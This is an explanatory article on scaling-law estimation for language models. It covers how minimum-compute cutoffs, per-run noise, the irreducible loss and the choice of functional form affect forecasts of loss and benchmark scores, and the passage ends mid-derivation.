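# How the minimum compute budget in a scaling-law fit affects its forecasts for larger models

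## What a scaling-law fit is, and the two meanings of minimum compute

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to predict how a larger model will perform. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines this as estimating the loss of a model that takes a lot of compute to train by training models that take less. Developers of large language models use these forecasts to decide how big a model to build and how much text to train it on.

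The forecast depends on which small models go into the fit, especially how much compute they used. When researchers refer to the minimum compute a fit needs, they sometimes mean the compute of the smallest run worth keeping and sometimes the compute the largest run must reach for the curve to be trustworthy.

### Compute, loss and benchmark scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run.

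The factor of six in 6ND comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Passing one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6N per token. This count leaves out some smaller costs, such as the part of the attention mechanism that grows with the length of the text. The omission seems to matter little at ordinary lengths. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted laws to their own models using 6ND instead of a fuller count, and the result did not visibly change.

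For example, the largest model in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) had 17.58 billion parameters and was trained on 357.4 billion tokens. Its training compute was about six times the product of those numbers, or 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs. A smaller model trained on more text could have used the same compute, so compute alone does not determine the outcome. For their main fits, the Apple researchers removed this ambiguity by training every model on about 20 tokens per parameter.

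Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

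Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that the model gets right. It is closer to what users care about, but it is awkward to fit with a formula because a model that guesses on four-option questions already scores about 25%, the chance level, and no model can score above 100%.

### The basic law

In its simplest form the law for loss is

L = E + A / Cᵃ

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. The positive constant A sets the size of the reducible loss, and the positive exponent a sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

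As a hypothetical example, suppose E is 2, a is 0.1 and A is about 63. A run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs has a loss of 3.00, and runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs have losses of 2.79, 2.63, 2.50 and 2.40. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining loss above E, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, shows:

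log(L − E) = log A − a log C

The slope is −a, and forecasting means extending the line to the right. E isn't known beforehand, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the same small runs used to estimate A and a. Many studies also use a longer version with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D), L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which can handle models with different ratios of tokens to parameters.

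"Law" is too strong a word for these formulas. Zhao treats them as empirical regularities that hold within one controlled family of models, where the architecture, data mixture, tokenizer and optimizer stay comparable from run to run.

### How a fit is made and tested

The forecaster first picks a functional form, which is a formula whose coefficients don't yet have values. The forecaster then trains models and searches numerically for the coefficients that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. Choshen and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted and measured losses, while other groups use variants that give less weight to outliers.

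A curve can pass close to every run in the fit and still predict larger runs poorly. Testing its forecasts therefore requires a larger run that played no part in choosing the coefficients, called a held-out run. The extrapolation factor measures how far a forecast extends beyond the fit. It is the compute of the predicted model divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit.

An unusually clean example comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. They fitted the longer version of the law to 136 data points at ten compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. They trained five bigger models only after making the fit, then compared the results with its predictions.

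| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Extrapolation factor | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

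All five predictions were within 1% of the measured loss, and the largest error was on the model closest to the small runs used in the fit, so the error did not simply grow with distance from those runs. But the percentages make the forecast look slightly better than it was, because the measured loss fell by only 0.0276 across the five models, and the largest error, 0.0052, is nearly a fifth of that. The fit also barely constrained the irreducible loss, since values from 0 to about 0.2 described the small runs about equally well.

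Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed did not report this kind of test or any other meaningful validation of their laws.

### Two ways to average the misses

Two common measures of forecast error are averages over several predictions. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured scores, ignoring sign. Mean relative error (MRE) is the same average, but with each gap taken as a percentage of the measured score.

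MAE and MRE can differ widely. Suppose a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 10% on another, and the forecast misses each by 2 points. The MAE is 2 points, but the relative errors are 2.5% and 20%, so the MRE is 11.25%, and most of it comes from the benchmark with the low score.

When Krajewski and colleagues test how much compute each formula needs, they count an extrapolation as reliable if its MRE is below 10%. With their preferred formula, they missed the measured scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 5.6 points on average, a relative error of 9.7%. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, they missed by only 1.5 points on average, but the relative error was 13.4%. By the 10% standard, only the GSM8K forecast counts as reliable, even though the LBPP forecast was much closer in points.

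For loss, Choshen and colleagues use the same relative measure, which they call absolute relative error. Training the same architecture again from a different random start can change the result by up to 3.5%. They report that scaling laws typically achieve an error of about 4% at best, and argue that researchers can still use a law with an error of up to 20% to distinguish between many of the design choices they want to compare.

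### The lower cutoff and the upper cutoff

The fitting window is the range of compute covered by the runs in a fit. The lower cutoff is the compute of the smallest run in the fit, and the upper cutoff is the compute of the largest. Any larger runs are held out to test the fit.

Imagine five runs, at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, and a forecaster who wants to predict the last of them.

| Choice | Runs in the fit (FLOPs) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Extrapolation factor to 10²² |
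|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every smaller run | 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 10 |
| Raise the lower cutoff | 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10 |
| Reduce the upper cutoff | 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100 |

Raising the lower cutoff drops small runs from the fit but doesn't change how far the curve must extrapolate to the target. Lowering the upper cutoff also drops a run, but it lengthens the extrapolation, so the target is now at a hundred times the compute of the largest fitted run instead of ten.

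The cutoffs matter because real runs scatter around the curve L = E + A/Cᵃ, and because very small models may not follow the same curve as large ones. If every run sat exactly on the curve, any three would determine its three unknowns, and every window would give the same answer. Each of the two narrower windows in the table contains only three runs, so the curve can pass through all of them even if it is wrong, and there is no fourth run to check it against.

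The two effects of the upper cutoff also make experiments harder to interpret. When a forecast improves as the upper cutoff rises, the larger runs may have carried better information about the curve, or the target may just have been closer. An experiment that varies the upper cutoff but keeps the target fixed cannot separate these explanations.

Both cutoffs appear in the literature, often without a clear label. Li and colleagues describe studies that drop their smallest models before fitting, which sets a lower cutoff. Krajewski and colleagues use "minimum FLOPs threshold" for an upper cutoff, where the fitted runs stop and the test runs begin. Their main fit had both cutoffs, with fitted runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and test models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the upper cutoff. A forecaster following a "minimum of 10²⁰ FLOPs" would therefore discard runs below that budget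 if it is a lower cutoff, but would need fitted runs that reach it if it is an upper cutoff.

### Why forecasters want small runs to be enough

Cost rises in proportion to compute. The research group Epoch AI converts FLOPs to dollars by dividing them by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Its formula uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chip reaches 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs costs about $1.40 and a run of 10²² FLOPs costs about $14,000. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, Epoch AI's approximate figure for xAI's model Grok 4, costs about $700 million.

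A developer can repeat the first of these hundreds of times with different settings, and the last perhaps once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company worked on predictable scaling mainly because extensive tuning is not feasible on a run of that size. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

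Smaller developers plan in the same way. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls extrapolation to unseen regimes the primary practical use of a scaling law, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a typical example. The researchers wanted to match the estimated benchmark performance of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They predicted from their fits that a 7.4-billion-parameter model built with their own method would match it. They trained that model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run, and its loss was on or slightly below the predicted curve.

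Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, point out that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so if a fit could rest on models that small, many university groups could produce one. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a forecaster keeps the same upper cutoff while forecasting for frontier models, the extrapolation factor grows just as fast.

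Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extrapolated beyond its data, or on how wide a range of compute the data should cover. How does the forecast for a large model change when a forecaster moves the lower cutoff of that range, or the upper one? Which functional forms still give a usable forecast when the range is poorly chosen?

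## How an error in one small run changes the forecast

Every measured loss contains some error, whether from the run's random initialization or from a badly chosen learning rate. Changing the minimum compute budget changes which of these errors enter the fit and how much each one affects the forecast.

The effect of one small run's error on the forecast is easiest to calculate when the forecaster already knows the irreducible loss. Subtracting it from the total loss makes the scaling law a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the forecaster only has to estimate the line's height and slope.

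### The forecast as a weighted sum

A line fitted to two runs, at 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPs, can be extended to forecast the loss at 10²³ FLOPs. On a logarithmic axis, the runs are three units apart and the target is two units beyond the larger one. If y₁ and y₂ are the logarithms of the smaller and larger runs' reducible losses, the forecast is y₂ + ⅔(y₂ − y₁), or about 1.67y₂ − 0.67y₁. Because y₁ has a negative coefficient, the forecast is too low if the smaller run's loss is too high, which makes the line fall too steeply.

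With more runs the line can't pass through every point, and ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps. Lourie and colleagues use standard regression theory to trace an error in one run through such a fit. Write xⱼ for the logarithm of run j's compute, yⱼ for the logarithm of its reducible loss, K for the number of runs, x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, and S for the sum of the squared deviations (xⱼ − x̄)². The least-squares slope is

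b = Σ (xⱼ − x̄) yⱼ / S

The line passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), so at a target x* the forecast is ȳ + b(x* − x̄). Both ȳ and b are weighted sums of the measured values, which makes the forecast one too. The weight of run j is

wⱼ = 1/K + (xⱼ − x̄)(x* − x̄) / S

An error of ε in yⱼ moves the forecast by exactly wⱼε. The weights add up to 1, so an error shared by all the runs moves the forecast by the same amount. Errors that differ between the two ends of the window change the line's slope, and the effect on the forecast grows with distance from the window.

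For runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, x̄ is 19.5 and S is 5. The table gives the weights for a target of 10²³ FLOPs with all four runs, without the smallest run, and without the largest.

| Runs in the fit | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | Noise variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Lower cutoff raised to 10¹⁹ | – | −1.17 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 4.83 |
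| Upper cutoff reduced to 10²⁰ | −1.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | – | 8.33 |

The last column is the sum of the squared weights. If the runs' random errors are independent and have equal variance, this sum is the variance of the forecast divided by the variance of one run.

Under the hypothetical law from the previous section, with an irreducible loss of 2 and an exponent of 0.1, the true loss at 10²³ FLOPs is 2.316. If the forecaster measures 3.05 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs instead of the correct 3.00, the forecast drops to 2.304. The same error at 10²¹ FLOPs raises the forecast to 2.358. The error in the largest run changes the forecast more, partly because that run has more weight in the forecast and partly because 0.05 is a tenth of its reducible loss, compared with a twentieth for the smallest run.

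Lourie and colleagues also show that when runs are evenly spaced, their weights depend on the number of steps to the target but not on the size of those steps. Four runs spanning a single order of magnitude therefore have the weights in the first row when the target is only 4.6 times larger than the largest run. With a narrower range of runs, a fit can't forecast as far beyond its largest run without becoming more sensitive to errors, however large the runs are.

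### What it costs to drop the smallest run

Raising the minimum compute budget removes the systematic error from models too small to follow the curve, but it also narrows the range of budgets in the fit, which makes the forecast noisier. In the example, the forecast's noise variance rises from 2.70 to 4.83 times that of a single run, so its standard deviation rises from 1.64 to 2.20 times that of a single run.

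Suppose the smallest run has a systematic error of B on the logarithmic scale, and the noise in every run has standard deviation σ. The forecast's expected squared error is 2.70σ² + (0.8B)² if the run is kept and 4.83σ² if it is dropped, so keeping it is better when |B| is below about 1.8σ. For example, if the noise is 2% of the reducible loss, keeping the smallest run is better until its systematic error reaches about 3.7%.

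This break-even point is calculated from the weights and is not a published finding. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the irreducible loss and wants to minimize expected squared error, that the noise on the logarithmic scale is independent and equally large in all four runs, and that the other three runs have no systematic error.

The break-even point doesn't depend on the distance to the target. For a target of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the noise variance is 6.30σ² with the smallest run and 12.83σ² without it, but the break-even point is still 1.8σ, because the squared error added by the bias and the variance removed by keeping the run grow in proportion. A systematic error of that size is also one standard deviation of the gap between the smallest run and a line through the other three (variance 3.33σ²). An unbiased run would miss the line by at least that much about one time in three,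 so the forecaster can't tell from four runs whether to drop the smallest.

Averaging n runs at each budget reduces the noise but not the systematic error, so the break-even point falls to 1.8σ/√n, or about 0.6σ with ten runs per budget. The more precisely a forecaster has measured the small models, the stronger the case for leaving out any that are off the curve.

The most questionable assumption is that all runs are equally noisy. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the scatter of real runs around their fitted curves in six experiments and found no strong evidence that it varies with the compute budget. They took standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 as realistic. But they measured scatter in the loss, not in the logarithm of the reducible loss. Big runs have a smaller reducible loss, so the same noise in the loss is a larger fraction of it.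 In the example, this raises the break-even point to about 3.4 times the smallest run's noise.

Small models are more sensitive to their training settings than large ones, so a poorly tuned small run may be much noisier than the other runs. If its noise is more than about 2.1 times theirs, dropping it improves the forecast from an unweighted fit, even if the run has no systematic error.

All these variances describe the error in the fitted line. A new training run at the target adds its own noise, which in the example raises the variance of the gap between forecast and measurement from 2.70 to 3.70. *Practical Scaling Laws* warns that a common way of reporting uncertainty, refitting the law to resampled data and giving the spread of the predictions, omits this noise. It recommends building the interval from prediction errors on runs that lie along the direction of the extrapolation.

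### When the irreducible loss is unknown

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use synthetic runs to illustrate the simpler case, in which the irreducible loss is fixed and the power law is assumed to be correct. Even then, the band around the forecast widens with the logarithmic distance from the data. Forecasters almost never know the irreducible loss, and estimating it adds uncertainty that Zhao and Ren describe as coupled to the amplitude and the slope. Errors in two of these coefficients can offset an error in the third, so the fit may not reveal it.

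An alternative curve to the hypothetical law has an irreducible loss of 1.7 instead of 2.0, an exponent of 0.07 instead of 0.1, and an amplitude of 23.5 instead of about 63.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss if E = 2.0 | Loss if E = 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.000 | 2.991 | 0.009 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.794 | 2.799 | −0.005 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.631 | 2.636 | −0.005 |
| 10²¹ | 2.501 | 2.496 | 0.005 |
| 10²³ | 2.316 | 2.277 | 0.039 |
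| 10²⁵ | 2.200 | 2.118 | 0.082 |

At the four fitted budgets, the curves differ by at most 0.009 in loss. This is less than the smallest noise level that Czech and colleagues consider realistic, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the curves with one run at each budget. At 10²⁵ FLOPs the gap is nine times as large. The disagreement looks even larger when measured in compute, since the first curve predicts that reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 10²⁵ FLOPs and the second predicts about 8 × 10²³.

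In this example, a fit with an unknown irreducible loss E does not behave much like the straight-line case, although Lourie and colleagues suggest that it can. Without knowing E, we can't calculate the reducible loss and take its logarithm, so the fit uses the losses themselves. For small errors, the forecast is still approximately a weighted sum. The next table gives the weights for a target of 10²³, assuming equal noise in the loss. These weights are on a different scale from the earlier ones, which applied to logarithms.

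| Run (FLOPs) | Weight with E known | Weight with E estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −0.37 | 1.03 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.13 | −2.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | −0.87 |
| 10²¹ | 0.62 | 2.84 |
| Noise variance of the forecast | 0.73 | 13.9 |

The variance is 19 times larger, and the smallest run's weight has changed sign. When E is known, a loss that is too high at 10¹⁸ makes the line steeper and the forecast too low. When E is estimated, the same error makes the curve look more bent, as if it were levelling off sooner, so the forecast is too high. A forecaster who suspects that the smallest model trained badly therefore needs to know how the fit treated the irreducible loss to tell whether the forecast is too high or too low. The middle runs also matter more than before, because they help determine the bend.

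Raising the lower cutoff increases the forecast's variance much more when E is also estimated. Without the run at 10¹⁸, three runs remain for three unknowns, and the variance rises from 13.9 to 48.9 times the noise variance of one run. If one run has a noise of 0.01, the standard deviation of the forecast rises from 0.037 to 0.070, while the true loss falls by only 0.185 between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs. Under these assumptions, the smallest run is worth keeping until its systematic error reaches about 5.7 times the noise, compared with 2.4 times in the same kind of fit with E known. With an error that large, the forecast is poor whether the run is kept or dropped, so four single runs are too few to support both a higher lower cutoff and an estimate of E.

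### Why the early part of a curve reveals little about its end

Lowering E from 2.0 to 1.7 adds 0.3 to the apparent reducible loss of every run. That is a 30% increase for the smallest run in the example and a 60% increase for the largest. A flatter slope and a different amplitude offset nearly all of the change, leaving a slight bend smaller than the noise. If the largest run had been within 0.05 of the irreducible loss, the same change would have multiplied its apparent reducible loss by seven, which would be much harder to offset with a different slope.

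With the four runs in the example, the standard error of E is about 19 times the noise in a single run, so noise of 0.01 leaves E uncertain by about 0.19. If the four runs are spread over twice the range on a log scale, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOPs, the standard error falls to about 5 times the noise. The wider range helps because the reducible loss falls to a quarter of its starting value instead of a half. With an exponent of 0.1, each halving takes about a thousand times more compute.

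Real data show the same contrast. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted the basic law to models of images, video, mathematics and text. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the loss had nearly levelled off at around a billion parameters, and the estimated irreducible loss was 3.12 when fitted against model size and 3.13 when fitted against compute. For language, the paper reported a power law with no constant, because even the largest models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of one. The language exponent was 0.048, so halving the loss takes about two million times as much compute. The image exponent was 0.19, so halving the loss above the irreducible level takes about 40 times as much.

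Comparing two fits is a useful check, and sometimes they disagree. For mathematical problems, the same researchers got 0.28 from the model-size fit and 0.14 from the compute fit. They suspected that weight decay, a training setting, had affected the compute fit.

Adding more runs at the same small budgets helps only a little. Lourie and colleagues compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. They conclude that these estimates are unreliable until the law begins to saturate, and that ranking two designs by extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing their estimated irreducible losses.

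Subtracting each loss from the one before it makes the equations easier to solve but adds no information about where the curve levels off. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this method, which cancels the irreducible loss because every run contains the same amount of it. In the example, the three differences are 0.206, 0.163 and 0.130. Each is 0.794 times the one before, which gives the exponent of 0.1 directly. Zhao and Ren use this as a stable starting point for a fuller fit, and it is good for that. But the differences are small, and each contains the noise of two runs. If the loss at 10¹⁸ is too high by just 0.01, the ratio calculated from the first and last differences falls to 0.776, and the implied irreducible loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05.

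### Fits that agree with the data and disagree about the future

The best-known scaling law has been through this. In 2022 DeepMind fitted a five-coefficient law to the training runs behind its language model Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart and fitted the same formula again:

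- DeepMind's fit: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
- The refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the refit and DeepMind's formula predict losses within 0.01 of each other at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs. The gap grows to 0.04 at 10²³ FLOPs and 0.07 at 10²⁵. The refit predicts that reaching a loss of 1.91 takes 10²⁵ FLOPs, while DeepMind's formula predicts about a thirteenth of that.

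DeepMind's numerical search stopped before reaching the best coefficients, and the refit describes the recovered runs better by a margin far too large to be chance. Still, once Besiroglu and colleagues used DeepMind's unrounded coefficients, the difference in fit no longer looked striking on a plot. A forecaster who judged DeepMind's curve by eye would have had little reason to distrust it.

Completing the search doesn't determine the irreducible loss precisely either. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate. Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOPs under several rules for penalising large prediction errors, and got values between 1.83 and 1.91. Including DeepMind's original figure, estimates from largely the same runs differ by up to 0.21, which is about as large as the reducible loss that the refit predicts at 10²³ FLOPs.

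*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the uncertainty of a forecast into the noise around a single plausible fit, which the weighted sum measures, and the disagreement between plausible fits that extrapolate differently. An error bar around one fitted curve covers only the noise.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts can differ between curves that fit the same runs almost equally well. Their method divides the space of possible coefficients into boxes, calculates the best fit that any coefficients in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes where that fit is too poor. The remaining boxes must contain every near-optimal curve. On a synthetic set of runs, they found two curves whose misfit was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to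 reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

The 1% tolerance is their choice, not a confidence level. In a least-squares fit to fewer than about 100 runs, one standard error corresponds to more than a 1% rise in misfit, so ordinary statistical uncertainty would allow an even wider set of curves.

Mlodozeniec and Frei then analyzed four real sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs and 149 of Apple's. They fitted each set by the usual method, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a target loss. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the usual method's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. The box method would have needed too much computation to solve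 the full five-coefficient problem at such fine tolerances, so they looked for the extreme curves with a local search. That search can miss more extreme curves, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

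## Four formulas for predicting benchmark scores from compute

A loss forecast helps a developer choose between designs, but it doesn't give the number of test questions the finished model will answer correctly. That benchmark score can be predicted directly from compute, or in two stages, by predicting loss from compute and then converting it into a score. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tried two formulas of each kind on the same training runs, with the upper compute cutoff fixed at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

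### Apple's runs and benchmarks

The study's 130 runs cover 48 compute budgets and five token-to-parameter ratios from 10 to 160. The main runs use the same transformer design and the same data mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The researchers tuned the learning rate on a small model and used a standard rule to carry it over to the larger ones, which reduces the risk that badly tuned small runs distort the fit.

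They scored the models on twelve benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ are multiple-choice science tests, and PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense. WebQS and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and only an exact answer counts as correct. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The other three are the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming tests HumanEval and LBPP.

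The comparison uses the main runs, which have 20 tokens per parameter. Eight of their compute budgets are above the cutoff, ranging from 7.0 × 10²¹ to 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs. Four of them are less than twice the cutoff, so the average errors below mostly reflect short extrapolations.

### The formulas

In the table, Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is the training compute and L is the loss. The other letters are coefficients, and a and b mean something different in each row.

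| Form | Formula | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | −log Q = A / C^α | 2 |
| BNSL with one break | Q = a + b C^(−c₀) [1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) | 6 |
| Two-stage linear | L from C, then Q = a + bL | 2, plus the loss step |
| Two-stage logistic | L from C, then Q = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b | 4, plus the loss step |

The direct power law applies to the negative logarithm of the score. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, using Q′ = (Q − Q_chance)/(1 − Q_chance). When fitting this law, they drop runs that score less than 5 points above chance.

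Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs has a rescaled score of 20% and α is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies −log Q by about 0.71.

| Compute (FLOPs) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log Q | 3.21 | 2.27 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Score | 4.0% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 44.6% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

The gains per step grow from 6 points to almost 13 and then shrink, so the curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis. −log Q falls as a power law, but converting it back to Q compresses differences between low scores. The curve is steepest where −log Q equals 1, at a rescaled score of about 37%, which is a raw score of about 53% on a four-option test.

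Krajewski and colleagues rejected a plain power law fitted to the score itself because its gains shrink from the start, whereas the ARC-Easy and HellaSwag scores in their data first accelerate and then slow down.

Taking logarithms again turns the direct law into a straight line, log(−log Q) = log A − α log C. This is the easy case from the previous section, where the forecaster already knows where the curve levels off. The formula has no constant like the irreducible loss, on the assumption that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. That is not quite true, because real benchmarks contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions, so the researchers also give a version with an adjustable ceiling.

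BNSL is a more flexible curve that Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023. The part of the score that varies with compute follows a power law with exponent −c₀ well below the break at d₁ and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. f₁ sets how gradually the exponent changes, a is a constant and b sets the scale.

For the two-stage forms, Krajewski and colleagues use negative log-likelihood as the loss. If the step from compute to loss is the basic law with its three coefficients, the linear version has five coefficients in total and the logistic version has seven. Some of them are redundant once the steps are joined. Substituting the basic law into Q = a + bL gives

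Q = (a + bE) + bA / C^α

This formula has only three independent coefficients and is a plain power law in the score, a shape the researchers had already rejected. The same substitution leaves the logistic version with five independent coefficients and an S-shape.

### How the two direct forms compared

The table gives the errors of the direct forms on the held-out models. MAE is in percentage points and MRE is in per cent.

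| Benchmark | Power law MAE | BNSL MAE | Power law MRE | BNSL MRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 5.55 | 2.37 | 7.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 2.86 |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 | 1.86 | 1.06 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 | 3.74 | 2.15 |
| Winogrande | 1.19 | 3.63 | 1.64 | 4.93 |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 0.33 | 7.28 | 1.46 |
| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 4.24 | 6.17 | 10.13 |
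| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 0.43 | 3.45 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 8.07 | 9.67 | 13.90 |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 2.93 | 5.11 | 8.29 |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 0.66 | 13.43 | 6.70 |
| Average | 2.03 | 2.54 | 4.72 | 4.96 |

Each form has the smaller MAE on six benchmarks, and their median errors are almost equal, at 1.7 and 1.6 points. The power law has the lower average error because BNSL's MAE is, on average, about 2 points higher on the benchmarks where it does worse and only about 1 point lower where it does better. A curve with six coefficients can follow a real change of slope that a two-coefficient curve misses, but it can also fit noise near the cutoff as if it were a change of slope.

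By the 10% standard, the power law fails only on LBPP, while BNSL fails on TriviaQA and GSM8K. But BNSL misses the standard on TriviaQA by only 0.13 percentage points, and the power law meets it on GSM8K by only 0.33. The number of passes at this one cutoff is therefore weak evidence of which form is better. Krajewski and colleagues also repeat the comparison at other upper cutoffs, which is a stronger test.

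### How the two-stage forms compared

In the comparison of all four forms, the two-stage errors are about two to three times as large as the direct ones.

| Form | MRE on held-out models | MAE on held-out models | R² on fitted runs | Root-mean-square error on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 0.986 | 1.1 points |
| BNSL | 2.7% | 2.0 points | 0.993 | 0.7 points |
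| Two-stage linear | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 0.943 | 2.3 points |
| Two-stage logistic | 6.4% | 4.7 points | 0.974 | 1.7 points |

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for, so a value closer to 1 means a closer fit.

These figures match the averages over five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag) for both direct forms and both error measures. The comparison therefore seems to cover only those five, although Krajewski and colleagues describe the figures as averages over all benchmarks. The averages over all twelve benchmarks are 4.72% and 4.96%. The comparison leaves out GSM8K, on which both direct forms had their largest errors in points, and the programming tests.

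The comparison covers only five benchmarks, and the results vary a lot between them. The two-stage linear form's MRE has a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points across benchmarks, slightly more than its average, so one or two bad forecasts probably account for much of that average.

### Do errors in the two steps compound?

Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-stage results on compounding: the loss forecast is slightly wrong, and the conversion to a score amplifies the mistake. To check this, let g be the fitted curve from loss to score, L̂ the predicted loss of the large model, L its measured loss and Q its measured score. The error of the final forecast is

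g(L̂) − Q = [g(L̂) − g(L)] + [g(L) − Q] ≈ s(L̂ − L) + e

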